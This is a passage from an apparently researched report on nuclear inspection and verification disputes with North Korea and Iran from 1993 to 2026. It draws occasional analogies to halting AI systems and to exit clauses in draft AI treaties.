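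Officials had expected the unloading to take at least two months. North Korea brought in a machine that Western intelligence had not known about, ran it around the clock, and had removed nearly half the fuel by May 27. On June 2 the IAEA announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed. North Korea had destroyed the evidence without expelling the IAEA's inspectors, who were in the building and watched much of the unloading.

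Albright estimated that the unloaded fuel held about 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five bombs. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. On June 10 the Board cut off technical aid worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea responded by quitting the IAEA, though this did not end its inspection duties under the NPT. A week later former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and persuaded Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder and ruler, to freeze the program while talks continued.

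### Eight years of a monitored halt

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994. North Korea would stop running its reactor, stop building the larger ones, close the reprocessing plant, and leave the unloaded fuel in storage. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two modern reactors of 1,000 megawatts each. These were light-water reactors, whose fuel is harder to turn into bombs, and they would cost about $4 billion, over half of it from South Korea. The deal tied each side's steps to the other's:

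| Stage | North Korea's part | The American side's part |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Freeze the plutonium plants and let the IAEA monitor them | Supply heavy fuel oil, ease trade limits, begin moving toward diplomatic relations |
| Once the reactor contract is signed | Admit routine inspectors to plants outside the freeze | Begin building the reactors |
| When a significant portion is built | Come into full compliance and resolve the old plutonium question | Deliver the key nuclear components |
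| When the reactors are finished (target: 2003) | Finish dismantling the old plants | Hand over the reactors |

Checking the freeze was fairly simple. Inspectors lived at Yongbyon, sealed the plants and watched them with cameras. Alvarez (2020), who visited as an American official, recalls some 48 tons of used fuel in a pool of water. American technicians packed the fuel rods into canisters, which the IAEA sealed. A reactor the size of Yongbyon's is also hard to run in secret, because it gives off heat that satellites can detect.

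The freeze held, and North Korea made no new plutonium until 2003. It never finished the two larger reactors. The smaller of the two was due in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year. If it had opened on time, it might have produced about 300 kilograms by 2002. Jung and colleagues estimate that the old reactor produced about 80 kilograms in total through 2018.

Critics in Washington objected that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it had promised never to do, and that others would copy it. The IAEA disliked the schedule, which put off any visit to the two waste sites for at least five years. According to Fischer, the United States could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, but not its making more. That choice seems to have been sensible, because the old plutonium was enough for a bomb or two at most, while the larger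 reactors could have supplied several bombs a year.

### The enrichment dispute

The freeze covered the plants that both sides knew about. In October 2002 James Kelly, an American diplomat, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States had learned of a secret North Korean program to enrich uranium. Kelly's delegation reported that the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment directly, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants.

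The accusation was right in substance. Pakistan's president later confirmed that the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology, had supplied North Korea with centrifuges. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant with about 2,000 of them. North Korea's progress by 2002 is much less certain. American intelligence agencies had expected a working plant by about the middle of the decade, but in 2007 an official told the Senate that they had only moderate confidence that a production-scale program existed.

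North Korea also had complaints. Workers did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002, a few months before the target date, and the two countries still had no diplomatic relations.

In November the consortium stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the seals, covered or removed the cameras and announced that it would restart the reactor. It ordered the inspectors out on December 27, and they left on the 31st, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

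The United States had good reason to object to the enrichment, but the program was probably years from producing a bomb. The United States responded by ending the deal that kept five bombs' worth of plutonium under seal, and it had no plan for keeping that plutonium where it was.

### Out of the treaty

On January 10, 2003, North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the treaty, according to the English text in "The World and Japan" Database (2003). It had suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal one day before the notice period ended, so it reckoned that only one day remained. It added that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons "at this stage."

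The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February. The Council did not discuss the matter until April 9, the day before a new three-month withdrawal notice would have expired. Its members expressed concern but adopted nothing, because China opposed even a formal statement. By then the United States was at war in Iraq. A few days earlier, North Korea's foreign ministry had said Iraq's fate proved that disarming through inspections invites an attack.

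North Korea restarted the reactor, extracted the plutonium from the fuel that had been under seal since 1994, and tested a nuclear device on October 9, 2006. The Security Council did not impose sanctions or demand that North Korea return to the treaty until after this test.

Inspectors returned once, under a 2007 deal in which North Korea shut the reactor again. The next year it blew up the cooling tower in front of television cameras, but talks then broke down over how to verify its nuclear declaration. In April 2009 the Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, who have not returned. In May it tested a second nuclear device.

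### Was the withdrawal valid?

The Acronym Institute records that Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head in 2003, answered at once that a withdrawal takes three months. The NPT contains no procedure for suspending a notice, so one can argue in ElBaradei's favor that North Korea had cancelled the old notice and had to begin again. The purpose of the notice period also supports this, because it gives other governments time to respond to the stated reasons, and North Korea's reasons in 2003 were partly new. North Korea could point out that the United States had signed a statement that used the word "suspend". This is the better of North Korea's two arguments, but only slightly, and it stopped mattering on April 10, 2003, when three months had passed even counting from January 2003.

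North Korea cited a military exercise and an inspection request as its reasons for leaving. Russia, Britain and the United States, which hold the treaty's official texts, doubted that these were the "extraordinary events" that Article X requires. But their statement to the UN's disarmament conference said only that they "question" the reasons (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993, *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*), and nobody has the power to overrule the departing state's judgment. Some lawyers argue that a state already in breach of the treaty cannot withdraw in good faith, though the text sets no such condition.

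The other members have avoided deciding whether North Korea has left the treaty. Accepting the withdrawal would confirm that a state can cheat and then leave, while rejecting it would mean they have a member with nuclear weapons and no inspections. At their meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on the table.

Under the general rules on treaties, a state that withdraws remains legally responsible for violations it committed as a member, and the Security Council affirmed this for the NPT in 2009. The Board had found North Korea in breach in 1993, long before it left. The Council's demands since 2006 also bind North Korea whether or not it belongs to the treaty. But inspectors lose their rights when a state's membership ends, and without them other governments have trouble proving what violations the state is responsible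 for. The same problem would matter if Iran carried out its threats to leave, or if a state used exit clauses like those in draft AI treaties.

### What the IAEA can see in 2026

The agency now monitors North Korea through satellite images and published material. In a report of August 28, 2026, it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images taken during construction with official photographs of a June visit by Kim Jong Un, the current leader. The building has room for up to 28 centrifuge cascades, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). An annex at another enrichment site, Kangson, appears to have started operating in January.

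The expansion has continued. On November 18 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Board that North Korea had built an extension to its original Yongbyon enrichment plant between mid-September and late October. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) also reports that the old plutonium reactor is probably in its seventh run and that a newer light-water reactor has been operating since April.

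The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a research group in London, that the enrichment plants together could make about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, or roughly 13 significant quantities. In March, the Federation of American Scientists estimated the arsenal at about 60 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026).

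These estimates come from outside observers. Grossi said in April that production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, according to Euronews (2026). Satellite images can show a roof and a row of cooling units, but not how well the centrifuges run or where the uranium goes.

North Korea no longer hides the program's existence. In 1992 it planted trees over a waste store to hide it, but in 2026 its newspapers print photographs of centrifuge halls. In September 2025 its diplomats in Vienna called its nuclear status irreversible and denied that the IAEA had any right to interfere. Having left the treaty, North Korea now openly refuses inspection, which is much easier for a government that already has the bomb.

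### Why North Korea could afford to leave

Seoul lies about 50 kilometers from the North Korean border, within range of artillery there. In June 1994 the Pentagon had a plan to bomb Yongbyon and expected the strike to succeed. William Perry, the defense secretary, decided against recommending the strike because it would probably have started a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The threat to Seoul protected North Korea long before it had a nuclear weapon. Iraq had no comparable deterrent when it was attacked in 1981 and 2003.

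China protected North Korea at the UN. It abstained in 1993, opposed sanctions in 1994, as Japan did at first, and kept the Security Council silent in 2003. China did not want North Korea to have nuclear weapons, but it was more worried about a war or a collapse on its border. It voted for sanctions after the 2006 nuclear test, then enforced them loosely.

North Korea also had little to lose economically. Its foreign trade in 2002 was between $2 billion and $3 billion, or around $100 per person, while South Korea's was over $300 billion. The most valuable things it gave up were the fuel oil shipments, which had already stopped, and two reactors that were years behind schedule. The Security Council banned most of its exports in 2016 and 2017, but North Korea had tested four bombs before the first of those bans passed.

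## Iran from 2002 to 2018: negotiating while building

Unlike North Korea, Iran stayed in the NPT. It kept admitting inspectors, at least to the plants it had declared, and rarely stopped negotiating for long. It was testing a handful of centrifuges in the summer of 2003 and had about 19,000 ten years later. In 2015 it agreed to disconnect two-thirds of them, and it was still complying with that deal when the United States withdrew in May 2018.

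### The workshop in Tehran

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The IAEA asked to visit and arranged a date in October, but Iran postponed the visit until February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). ElBaradei, the agency's head, then saw two enrichment plants under construction at Natanz. The pilot plant was to hold about 1,000 centrifuges and the main plant more than 50,000.

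Building Natanz in secret had not in itself broken the rules. Under a 1976 arrangement, Iran had to describe a new plant to the IAEA only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, and none had arrived. Within days of the visit, Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

The inspectors doubted that Iran could have developed its centrifuges without testing them with uranium. They asked to visit the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, which made centrifuge parts. Iran refused, saying such visits were compulsory only under the Additional Protocol, which it had not signed. Iran had a point, because a factory that makes parts is not a nuclear facility under the basic safeguards agreement. It then gave way in stages, showing inspectors part of the site in March and all of it in May, and letting them take swipe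 samples in August. By then it had moved the equipment to another company and renovated one of the buildings.

The samples contained enriched uranium anyway. Iran had claimed that 1.9 kilograms of missing uranium gas had leaked through faulty valves, but in October it admitted using the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report. The report described a "policy of concealment," but the agency had so far found no evidence of a weapons program.

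Some uranium particles in the swipe samples were enriched to about 70 percent, although Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent. Iran blamed contaminated parts bought through a foreign smuggling network. The IAEA's November 2004 report concluded that the evidence tended to support this explanation for much of the contamination. The swipes had exposed a lie about testing, but they also made Iran look much closer to having bomb material than it probably was.

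Iran delayed access elsewhere too. Inspectors asked in May 2003 to see a laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad and got in that August, after Iran had removed the equipment it had used to enrich uranium. At Lavisan-Shian, a defense research site in Tehran, Iran demolished every building before inspectors arrived in June 2004, saying the city wanted the land back. Soil samples showed no nuclear material, but the IAEA noted that the demolition would have made any very hard to detect.

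### What counted as suspension

In September 2003 the IAEA's Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to disclose its past work. Hassan Rouhani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, took charge of the response. He faced much the same dilemma as Saddam Hussein. Rouhani (2005) recalled in *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* that officials feared Iran's case would go to the UN Security Council whether its confession was full or incomplete.

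Iranian officials looked for governments that would block a referral to the Security Council. On October 21, 2003, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom came to Tehran. Iran promised to disclose its past nuclear work, sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment. By Rouhani's account, the ministers promised in return to keep the case out of the Council, and in November they did so despite American pressure.

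The agreed statement committed Iran to suspend enrichment "as defined by the IAEA," but the two sides had not settled on a definition. On November 10 Iran told the agency that it would stop all activities at Natanz and produce no feed material for enrichment. A more detailed note in December narrowed this commitment. Iran would not run or install centrifuges or sign new contracts for making them, but workshops could keep making them under existing contracts.

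In February 2004 Iran also agreed to stop assembling centrifuges and making their parts. It then reported that three private companies would continue because of disputes over their contracts. In April it announced tests at Isfahan, where a new plant would turn yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. The IAEA objected that the tests amounted to making feed material. Iran replied that it had never promised not to make feed material, although its November message had said it would not.

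After the Board criticized these gaps in June, Iran resumed making centrifuges. It removed the IAEA's seals from the equipment and returned the seals to the inspectors in July. By October 10 it had assembled 1,274 rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge. It would not let the IAEA seal the ones it had tested. The agency reported that without seals, its monitoring of this work "cannot be considered effective."

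The Paris Agreement of November 2004 closed most of the loopholes by listing the activities Iran would suspend, including all uranium conversion and all manufacture of centrifuge parts. The suspension lasted until August 2005.

### The year that Iran gained

Iran had finished the plant at Isfahan by the time it suspended work there. Hossein Mousavian, one of Iran's negotiators, said on Iranian television in August 2005 that the country had needed another year to complete it. "Thanks to the negotiations with Europe we gained another year," he said, according to a translation by MEMRI, a Washington group that monitors Middle Eastern media. He added that if Iran had stopped when the IAEA first asked, it would never have completed the plant.

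Rouhani had said much the same to a council of senior officials, probably in the fall of 2004. *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran* (Kane, 2006) quotes him as saying that "by creating a calm environment," Iran had been "able to complete the work in Isfahan." He said Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems. During the talks, its stock of centrifuges had grown from about 150 to about 500 ready for use.

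These remarks describe Iran's method. It accepted a halt in general terms, argued over what the halt covered, and used the time to finish the work it had left out. It could then offer to suspend that work as a new concession. Rouhani hoped that other countries would eventually accept the result, as they had accepted Brazil's enrichment program and Pakistan's bomb, though he said Iran had never wanted a bomb.

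Kane takes the speech as confirmation that Iran used the talks as a smokescreen. But Rouhani and Mousavian were answering critics at home who thought they had conceded too much, so they had reason to make the delay sound more deliberate than it was. The Isfahan plant was also a poor example of deception, since Iran had declared it in 2000 and the IAEA had followed its construction.

The suspension also delayed Iran's enrichment program. Iran shut down its first cascade, of 164 centrifuges, in November 2003 and did not resume enrichment until 2006. In the same speech, Rouhani said that Iran would have had far fewer problems if it had declared its plants from the start. He wanted a settlement that let Iran keep enriching. He also wanted time, because he thought the United States was at its most dangerous just after its victory in Iraq.

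### Resolution 1696

In May 2005 the Europeans promised detailed proposals by August, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran had been suggesting compromises, including one that Mousavian put to a German diplomat, according to Common Dreams' *US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012). Under that plan, which Iran's leaders had not yet approved, Iran would run about 3,000 centrifuges and export everything they produced. The European proposal asked Iran to give up enrichment altogether. An Iranian official told the Arms Control Association that this demand violated the Paris Agreement.

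Iran presented its decision to resume work at Isfahan as a response to that demand, but it had announced the decision several days before the written proposal arrived. Iran's state news agency reported that senior officials made the decision in front of the Supreme Leader, with both the outgoing and the incoming president present (IRNA, *Aghamohammadi*, 2005), so it was not simply the work of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the hardliner who became president that month. The IAEA (2005) asked Iran to leave the seals in place until the agency had installed cameras. Iran removed the last seals on August 10.

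On September 24, 2005, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The resolution, published by the Acronym Institute, relied on violations that the IAEA had reported in November 2003. The European promise had therefore delayed the finding by nearly two years, and the Board waited until February 2006 to report the case to the Security Council. Iran then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily. In April it announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5 percent.

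Uranium enriched to 3.5 percent uranium-235 is suitable for reactor fuel, but most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is already done by then. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 3.5 percent it is one in 29, so for each uranium-235 atom, the centrifuges have already removed 111 of the 139 unwanted atoms. Reaching 90 percent, the level for a bomb, means removing nearly all of the remaining 28.

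On July 31, 2006, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1. It gave Iran until August 31 to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, "including research and development," and to let the IAEA verify the suspension. The resolution is one of the closest equivalents in the nuclear record to a demand to halt an AI system, because it was a binding order to halt a particular technology, issued to a government that had not lost a war.

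Iran had argued that the suspension was voluntary. Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, agrees, since the IAEA cannot order a state to stop enriching. But she argues that the resolution made suspension mandatory, because the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and their Charter obligations override other treaties, including any right to enrich under the NPT.

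Her argument is strong, but she doesn't address one weakness. The Charter lets the Council impose such measures once it determines that a threat to peace exists, but Resolution 1696 mentions only "proliferation risks." Most lawyers would treat the finding as implied, but Iran could at least point to the omission.

Javad Zarif, Iran's ambassador, rejected the order on the day it passed. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), he called it a violation of international law and of the NPT, and complained that the Council had refused to hear him before it voted. He said Iran had asked for three more weeks to answer the latest offer, while the Europeans had taken nearly five months to answer one of Iran's.

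Iran did not suspend enrichment, and in December the Council imposed sanctions. The Council added three more rounds by June 2010. In these years Iran was closer to openly refusing than to delaying, since it admitted it was enriching and said it would continue. But it still let inspectors into Natanz to count the centrifuges and measure the uranium.

| Date | State of the negotiations | Centrifuges |
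|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | European ministers visit Tehran | About 150, by Rouhani's count |
| October 2004 | The two sides dispute the scope of the suspension | 1,274 rotors assembled, none enriching |
| April 2006 | The European talks have failed | 164 enriching |
| November 2007 | Talks continue under UN sanctions | About 3,000 enriching |
| November 2009 | A plan to swap uranium for reactor fuel is collapsing | About 8,700 installed, 3,900 enriching |
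| November 2013 | An interim deal freezes the number | About 19,000 installed, roughly half enriching |
| January 2016 | The final deal takes effect | 5,060 enriching, about 1,000 more kept in place |

Most of the program's growth came between 2006 and 2013, when Iran was under sanctions and no suspension applied. The numbers stopped rising when an agreement specified what Iran had to stop and inspectors could check it. Talks alone did not slow the program, but they were not the main reason it grew. They probably contributed most by allowing Iran to complete Isfahan, because Natanz could not have run for long without gas to enrich.

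The table also suggests that holding out for zero centrifuges led to a worse deal. In 2005 the Europeans would not accept a program of about 3,000 centrifuges, but ten years later they and the United States accepted 5,060.

### Fordow

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, probably after learning that Western intelligence agencies already knew about it. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom, and that their agencies had been watching it for years.

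The legal dispute was about modified Code 3.1. In March 2007, after a new round of sanctions, Iran announced that it was returning to the 180-day rule. Under that rule it had reported Fordow early, because no nuclear material was due there for more than a year. The IAEA replied that a state cannot change such an arrangement on its own. It considered modified Code 3.1 still in force, which meant Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it.

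Even if Iran was free to drop the stricter rule, its defense depended on when it chose to build the enrichment plant. Iran said it made that decision in the second half of 2007, after it had dropped the rule. But satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. If the tunnels were meant for enrichment from the start, Iran had broken the rule while it still accepted it. Iran said it had taken over tunnels dug for another purpose.

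Iran described Fordow as a backup in case someone bombed Natanz, which was a reasonable fear after Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq. But the plant was designed for only about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station, though enough to make uranium for roughly one bomb a year. A government expecting an attack would have at least as much reason to bury a military plant as a civilian one. IAEA inspectors first visited in October 2009 and returned regularly. Iran later used the plant to enrich uranium to nearly 20 percent.

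### Parchin and the question of past weapons work

Parchin is a large military complex southeast of Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. By October 2004, the IAEA was asking to visit. The agency admitted that its legal authority to investigate weapons work was limited where no nuclear material was involved. Iran allowed two short visits in 2005. The inspectors picked buildings within an agreed area and found nothing unusual in them.

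In 2011 the IAEA reported that Iran had installed a large steel chamber elsewhere in the Parchin complex in about 2000. Such a chamber can contain the blast from tests of the explosives that squeeze a nuclear bomb's core. Inspectors asked early in 2012 to see the building, and Iran refused, arguing that they had already visited Parchin twice and that the two sides should first agree on how to settle all the remaining questions. Satellite images then showed workers washing down the site, knocking down nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt.

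The IAEA did not get into the building until September 2015, more than three and a half years after asking for access. Even then, Iranian technicians took the samples while the agency supervised. The chamber was not there. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove anything. The IAEA reported that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building was a chemical store, and that the work done there since 2012 had seriously damaged the agency's ability to investigate.

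In its final assessment of the weapons question in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, and that some work continued afterward. The effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills, and the IAEA had no credible signs of any such work after 2009. Iran denied ever having a weapons program, but the Board closed the inquiry.

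American intelligence agencies had reached a similar conclusion in 2007, when they judged that Iran halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, the same season the Europeans came to Tehran. Iran may have been stalling over enrichment while quietly giving up its weapons program, which was more dangerous. It could not get credit for ending that program because it never admitted to having one.

### Iran's case

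Iran mainly argued that the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT included enrichment, which no member had ever agreed to give up. Rouhani said Iran had tried to buy the technology from the Soviet Union and China, been turned down, and gone to the black market. He said Iran worked in secret partly because Western governments would otherwise have cut off its supplies. A foreign supplier did cancel the contract for the Isfahan plant in 1997. Iran received $62.5 million in compensation and built the plant itself, according to BASIC (2018), a security research group.

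Zarif told the Security Council that Iran had accepted more than 2,000 inspector-days in three years. He acknowledged that the IAEA could not yet rule out undeclared nuclear work in Iran, but said the same was true of 45 other countries. He also contrasted Iran's treatment with Israel's. South Korea was a closer comparison. It admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The IAEA's Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance.

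Iran also argued that inspection was dangerous. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranians whom the government described as nuclear scientists, and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. Iran blamed Israel. The Security Council had published Abbasi's name in a sanctions list in 2007. Iran also accused the IAEA of leaking confidential information and exposing scientists to their killers. During the same period, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Nobody has publicly shown that the assassins used information from inspectors, but the CIA's use of UN inspections in Iraq made the suspicion hard to dismiss.

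Iran also had a fair complaint about the evidence. Many of the documents describing its weapons work came from foreign intelligence agencies, which often would not let the IAEA give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries and said it could not respond to ones it had not seen.

Critics reply that Article IV protects only peaceful work, and that Iran hid its enrichment program for 18 years. The program also made little economic sense, since according to BASIC neither Isfahan nor Natanz was large enough to supply the power stations Iran said it was planning. South Korea's secret experiments were much smaller than Iran's program, and South Korea cooperated quickly once they became known.

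The killings came years after the refusals at Kalaye in 2003 and the demolition at Lavisan-Shian, so they cannot explain either. They may well help explain why Iran refused access to the suspicious building at Parchin, because the IAEA asked to see it within weeks of the fourth killing, when few governments would have opened a military site to foreigners. But fear of spies alone would not explain why Iran removed soil and laid asphalt there.

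### The 2015 deal

Rouhani became president in 2013 and made Zarif his foreign minister. That November they agreed to an interim freeze with the United States, the three European governments, Russia and China. The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015. Iran would accept limits on its program, and the other governments would lift most of the nuclear sanctions.

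| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Fordow | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge manufacture | IAEA surveillance of rotor production | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

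The limits reinforced one another. The permitted stockpile contained about 203 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. This included roughly 7 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. To make a bomb, Iran would have had to enrich mostly natural uranium, using about half as many centrifuges as it had been running. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year. Iran also removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and filled the core with concrete.

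Iran agreed to resume applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1. It also accepted checks beyond normal safeguards, such as remote monitoring of enrichment levels and surveillance of centrifuge factories (Menton, 2024, *What Iran Should Learn from Iraq's Escalation Playbook in the 1990s*).

The negotiators also tried to prevent another dispute over access like the one at Parchin. If the IAEA suspected undeclared work at a site, it would first ask Iran to explain. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing. From that request, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to resolve the matter. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it, for a total of 24 days.

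Decisions needed only five of the eight votes, so the United States, the three European countries and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. If Iran still refused, any of the other governments could take the dispute to the Security Council, where the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

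Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site, and that the real wait could be longer because the 24 days began only after the IAEA had asked for an explanation. Defenders replied that uranium is very hard to remove. Both sides could cite Iran's record. Iran had about six months to clean up Kalaye, and swipe samples still found enriched uranium there. At Parchin, where the suspected tests need not have involved enriched uranium, inspectors found only two ambiguous particles after years of clearing. The procedure was therefore a good safeguard against secret enrichment but a weak one against work on the rest of a bomb. It was still a large improvement on Parchin, where Iran had faced no deadline.

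The IAEA apparently never needed to start the clock before the United States left the deal. It repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments, and Menton notes that American intelligence agreed. Iran slightly exceeded its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water twice in 2016, and shipped the excess abroad each time. The Trump administration certified in April and July 2017 that Iran was complying.

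Trump objected mainly that the deal's most important limits would expire within 10 to 15 years and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. On April 30, 2018, Israel revealed that its agents had stolen an archive of Iran's old weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. The files made Iran's denials of this work even harder to believe and suggested that it had wanted to preserve the knowledge, but they did not show that it was breaking the deal's limits on enrichment. On May 8, Trump withdrew from the deal and announced that American sanctions would return.

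## Iran from 2018 to 2026: cutting back access under sanctions and attack

For a year after the United States left the 2015 deal, Iran kept to the deal's limits and waited for Europe to make up for the lost trade. European governments could do little, because American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that dealt with Iran. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would drop its commitments in steps about 60 days apart. By July it had exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment levels. It resumed enriching at Fordow in November, and in January 2020 it said it no longer accepted any limit on its centrifuges. Iranian officials cited clauses of the deal that let one party stop keeping its commitments if another party broke its own.

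Inspectors measured each of these steps as it happened. Iran had good reason to let them, because it wanted the United States to lift sanctions, and a violation adds pressure only if the other side can see it. From 2021, Iran also used the inspectors' access as leverage.

### Recordings for sanctions relief

In December 2020, days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past weapons work, parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the extra access it had given inspectors under the deal unless American sanctions were lifted. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, the rule on early notice of new plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access since that month to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges.

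Grossi had flown to Tehran a few days earlier and negotiated a stopgap under which the agency's cameras would keep recording but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran promised to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions within three months, and to erase them if not. The sanctions stayed in place, and the IAEA never got the recordings.

The threat of cutting access further also gave Iran some leverage. In September 2021 Western governments planned a resolution at the IAEA's Board rebuking Iran. They dropped it after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited Grossi for talks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*.

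When the Board did criticize Iran, Iran restricted monitoring or moved to expand enrichment. After a resolution in June 2022, it removed 27 cameras that the agency had installed under the deal. In September 2023 it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. The Board censured Iran again in November 2024, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. The United States and its European allies accused Iran of a "strategy of delay and obfuscation," as quoted in The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. Iran responded by announcing a further expansion of enrichment.

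Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent since April 2021, when an explosion damaged its Natanz plant and it blamed Israel. At that level, only two unwanted atoms remain for every three atoms of uranium-235. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced and stockpiled uranium this enriched.

### Traces from an old program

A separate dispute concerned uranium that Iran had never declared. The archive that Israel stole in 2018 gave the IAEA new places to look. Israel had also publicly named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, and when IAEA inspectors took samples there in 2019, they found particles of processed uranium.

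Early in 2020 the agency asked to visit two more places. Iran refused for months, objecting that the requests relied on Israeli intelligence. It gave way that August, after the Board had called on it to cooperate. Crisis Group records that inspectors took samples at one site and scheduled a visit to the other for September. They used their rights under the Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying five months later. Both sites had traces of uranium.

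Iran's explanations did not satisfy the IAEA. In May 2025 the agency sent the Board a full account of its investigation, which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes as clear and compelling evidence that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The IAEA connected the undeclared work at some of the sites to activities before 2003, so the traces were not evidence of a current bomb project. But leftover material could still exist, and a state has to account for all of it. Iran was also in the position Iraq had been in after 1991, because a full answer would have confirmed that it had lied earlier, in the inquiry the Board closed in 2015.

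On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. It cited "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material, and separately found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

### Suspension and the Cairo agreement

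Israel's campaign lasted 12 days, and on June 22 the United States joined it by striking three nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

Iran's parliament voted on June 25 to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president signed the law a week later. Under the law, inspections needed the approval of the Supreme National Security Council. Grossi replied that a national law could not suspend a safeguards agreement.

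At the end of August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions. On September 9, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met Grossi in Cairo and signed an agreement on how inspections would resume. The agreement covered every declared site, and Iran promised to report on the bombed ones and the nuclear material in them.

The Europeans were not persuaded, and the sanctions returned on September 28. The restored resolutions included Resolution 1696, which ordered Iran in 2006 to stop enriching uranium, although Russia and China deny that any of them are back in force. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the NPT, but Iran announced it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

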